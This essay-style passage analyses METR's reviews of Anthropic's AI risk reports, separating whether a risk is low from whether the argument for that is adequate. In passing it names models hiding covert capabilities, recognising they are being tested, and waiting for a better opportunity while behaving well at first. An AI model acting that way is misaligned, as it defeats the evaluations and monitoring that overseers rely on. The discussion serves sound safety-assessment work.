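| Has the second reviewer's doubts, but about a more capable model | 50% | 50% | 40% | 10% |

A reviewer who gives no credit to alignment or safeguards still gets an upper limit of 1% on the risk of catastrophe, because the model probably can't cause one. This doesn't establish whether a 1% risk of catastrophe is "low".

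In the last row, the evidence about alignment and safeguards is no worse than in the second row, but the limit is 50 times higher. If METR's reasoning is right, its agreement applies to the models of July 2026 and doesn't automatically carry over to their successors. Anthropic would need better evidence about alignment or safeguards before its models became so capable that METR's main reason no longer held.

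That reason is also open to challenge, because it is a kind of inability argument, like DeepMind's, and a model that hides its abilities could make the argument look stronger than it is. The first limitation Anthropic lists, that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, is an objection to this point.

### Verdicts on the claims

METR does not use the three verdicts. The reconstruction below treats Anthropic's eight claims as an "and" step, the usual form in Assurance 2.0, and covers the claims that METR's main reasons affect.

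| Claim | METR's judgement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. (1) | Their capabilities were probably limited. | true, if a best guess is enough |
| Severe, pervasive, unknown misalignment is very unlikely. (3) | The report is far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. | unsupported |
| Catastrophic harm is likely, or somewhat likely, to be mitigated. (5 and 6) | Monitoring seems weaker than the public evidence suggests. | unsupported |
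| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. (top claim) | This is probably right. | unsupported |
| Anthropic's argument establishes that the risk is low. | The argument is inadequate. | false |

A single unsupported subclaim is enough to make the top claim unsupported, so the remaining four claims can't change that result. None of METR's reasons makes any of the eight claims false. Weak monitoring, for example, might still catch a dangerous action.

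The verdict on the top claim does not reflect METR's opinion that the claim is probably right. In this scheme, METR's reasoning would be a second argument for the claim. Its subclaim would be that the models lacked the capabilities needed for catastrophic harm, and its sideclaim that a model without those capabilities is very unlikely to cause such harm, even if it is misaligned and poorly monitored. If assessors accepted both, they could replace Anthropic's argument with this one and judge the top claim true.

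Jon's father could be in METR's position. He might find a driving license and an insurer's record inadequate as evidence, but believe that Tim is a safe driver because he has often been Tim's passenger. He can then reject Jon's case and still let Tim drive. If he writes down his own reason, Jon's mother can question it, perhaps by asking whether Tim drives as carefully when no adult is in the car.

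### When "unsupported" acts like "false"

The last two rows of the verdict table use the distinction from the footnote by Bloomfield and colleagues. A verdict of "unsupported" means more work is needed when the claim is about the system, but is equivalent to "false" when the claim is about the argument.

The two claims differ because one is about how dangerous Anthropic's models are and the other is about whether Anthropic's argument is adequate. A badly written report doesn't make the models more dangerous. But if the reviewers read the argument and find that it lacks a necessary premise, they know that it does not establish its conclusion, without needing any further facts about the models.

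Let C be "the risk is low" and J be "this argument establishes that the risk is low". An argument can't establish something untrue, so

J ⊃ C

METR rejects J, but concluding from this that C is false would be denying the antecedent, the same mistake as inferring that a redundant system is unsafe because one unit has failed. If the risk turned out to be high, however, C would be false, and J would have to be false as well.

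"Unsupported" amounts to "false" only when the gap in the argument is real. If the top claim is unsupported only because of a doubt that nobody has investigated, the person who raised the doubt may have misread a page, and the argument may be adequate. Reviewers should investigate an objection before rejecting an argument over it.

The rejection also applies to only one version of the argument. If Anthropic added evidence that its assessment catches nearly all misaligned models, reviewers would have a new argument to judge. METR treated revisions this way twice earlier in 2026, when it reviewed an original report and a revised one separately.

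The choice between C and J can change whether a company releases a model. A rule that requires an acceptable best estimate of the risk could permit release based on METR's judgement. A rule that requires an adequate argument would not, at least until somebody wrote down METR's reasoning and it survived criticism. The stricter rule could delay the release of a harmless model, but the looser one would let a company keep using a poor argument for as long as its models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, and the company might not notice when that stopped being true.

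### METR's other reviews

METR had judged a claim separately from its supporting argument before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic acknowledged that METR and an internal review team both agreed with this risk level but doubted parts of the argument and evidence.

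In March, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It considered several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed most about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. The model might have recognized that it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misaligned behavior that the assessment had missed. These misses are evidence against a claim that the assessment catches all misaligned behavior. They don't show that it missed anything serious, but METR suspected that similar behavior remained undetected.

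METR's agreement rested partly on evidence outside the argument. METR would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic demonstration of new abilities. This is useful evidence against dangers that would appear quickly, but much weaker evidence against a model that waits for a better opportunity, since such a model would also behave well at first. Such evidence also can't support a decision to release a model, because it only becomes available after the release.

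METR drew the distinction more sharply in May, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." On the report's evidence alone, METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but evidence from elsewhere, after the report was finished, persuaded it to agree. This evidence supported C, but J remained false.

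In October, by contrast, the reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report, so they reached the same conclusion mainly by giving more weight to one part of the case than to the others.

Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That plausibility would not be enough to show that a claim that the models were below the threshold was false, but it would leave the claim unsupported. The distinction matters because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

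METR therefore agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in all five reviews. Readers who noticed only the agreement could mistakenly think that METR had approved all five arguments. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) included both the criticism and the agreement in his heading on the October review in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*: "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

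### Why METR gives best guesses

METR may use terms such as "best guess" and "plausible" because of the kind of claims it has to judge. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, wants outside investigators to spend less time testing the claims in a structured safety case and more time producing evidence, as scientists do.

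Her criticism is serious for the three-verdict scheme, because reviewers can't show that a claim is false unless they know what would contradict it. "The risk is low" is hard to refute if people disagree about what counts as low. A claim that the alignment assessment catches at least 90% of deliberately misaligned models would be much easier to test. A structured argument is still useful for finding such claims. Anthropic's numbered claims let critics separate its evidence about capabilities from its evidence about alignment, and someone can then look for better evidence where it is weakest.

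Cotra also wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether an overall judgement about risk is well founded. Outsiders need that evidence when METR agrees with Anthropic as much as when it criticises the company. Readers of the October review have to take its judgement about monitoring partly on trust, because the public report leaves out the examples behind it.
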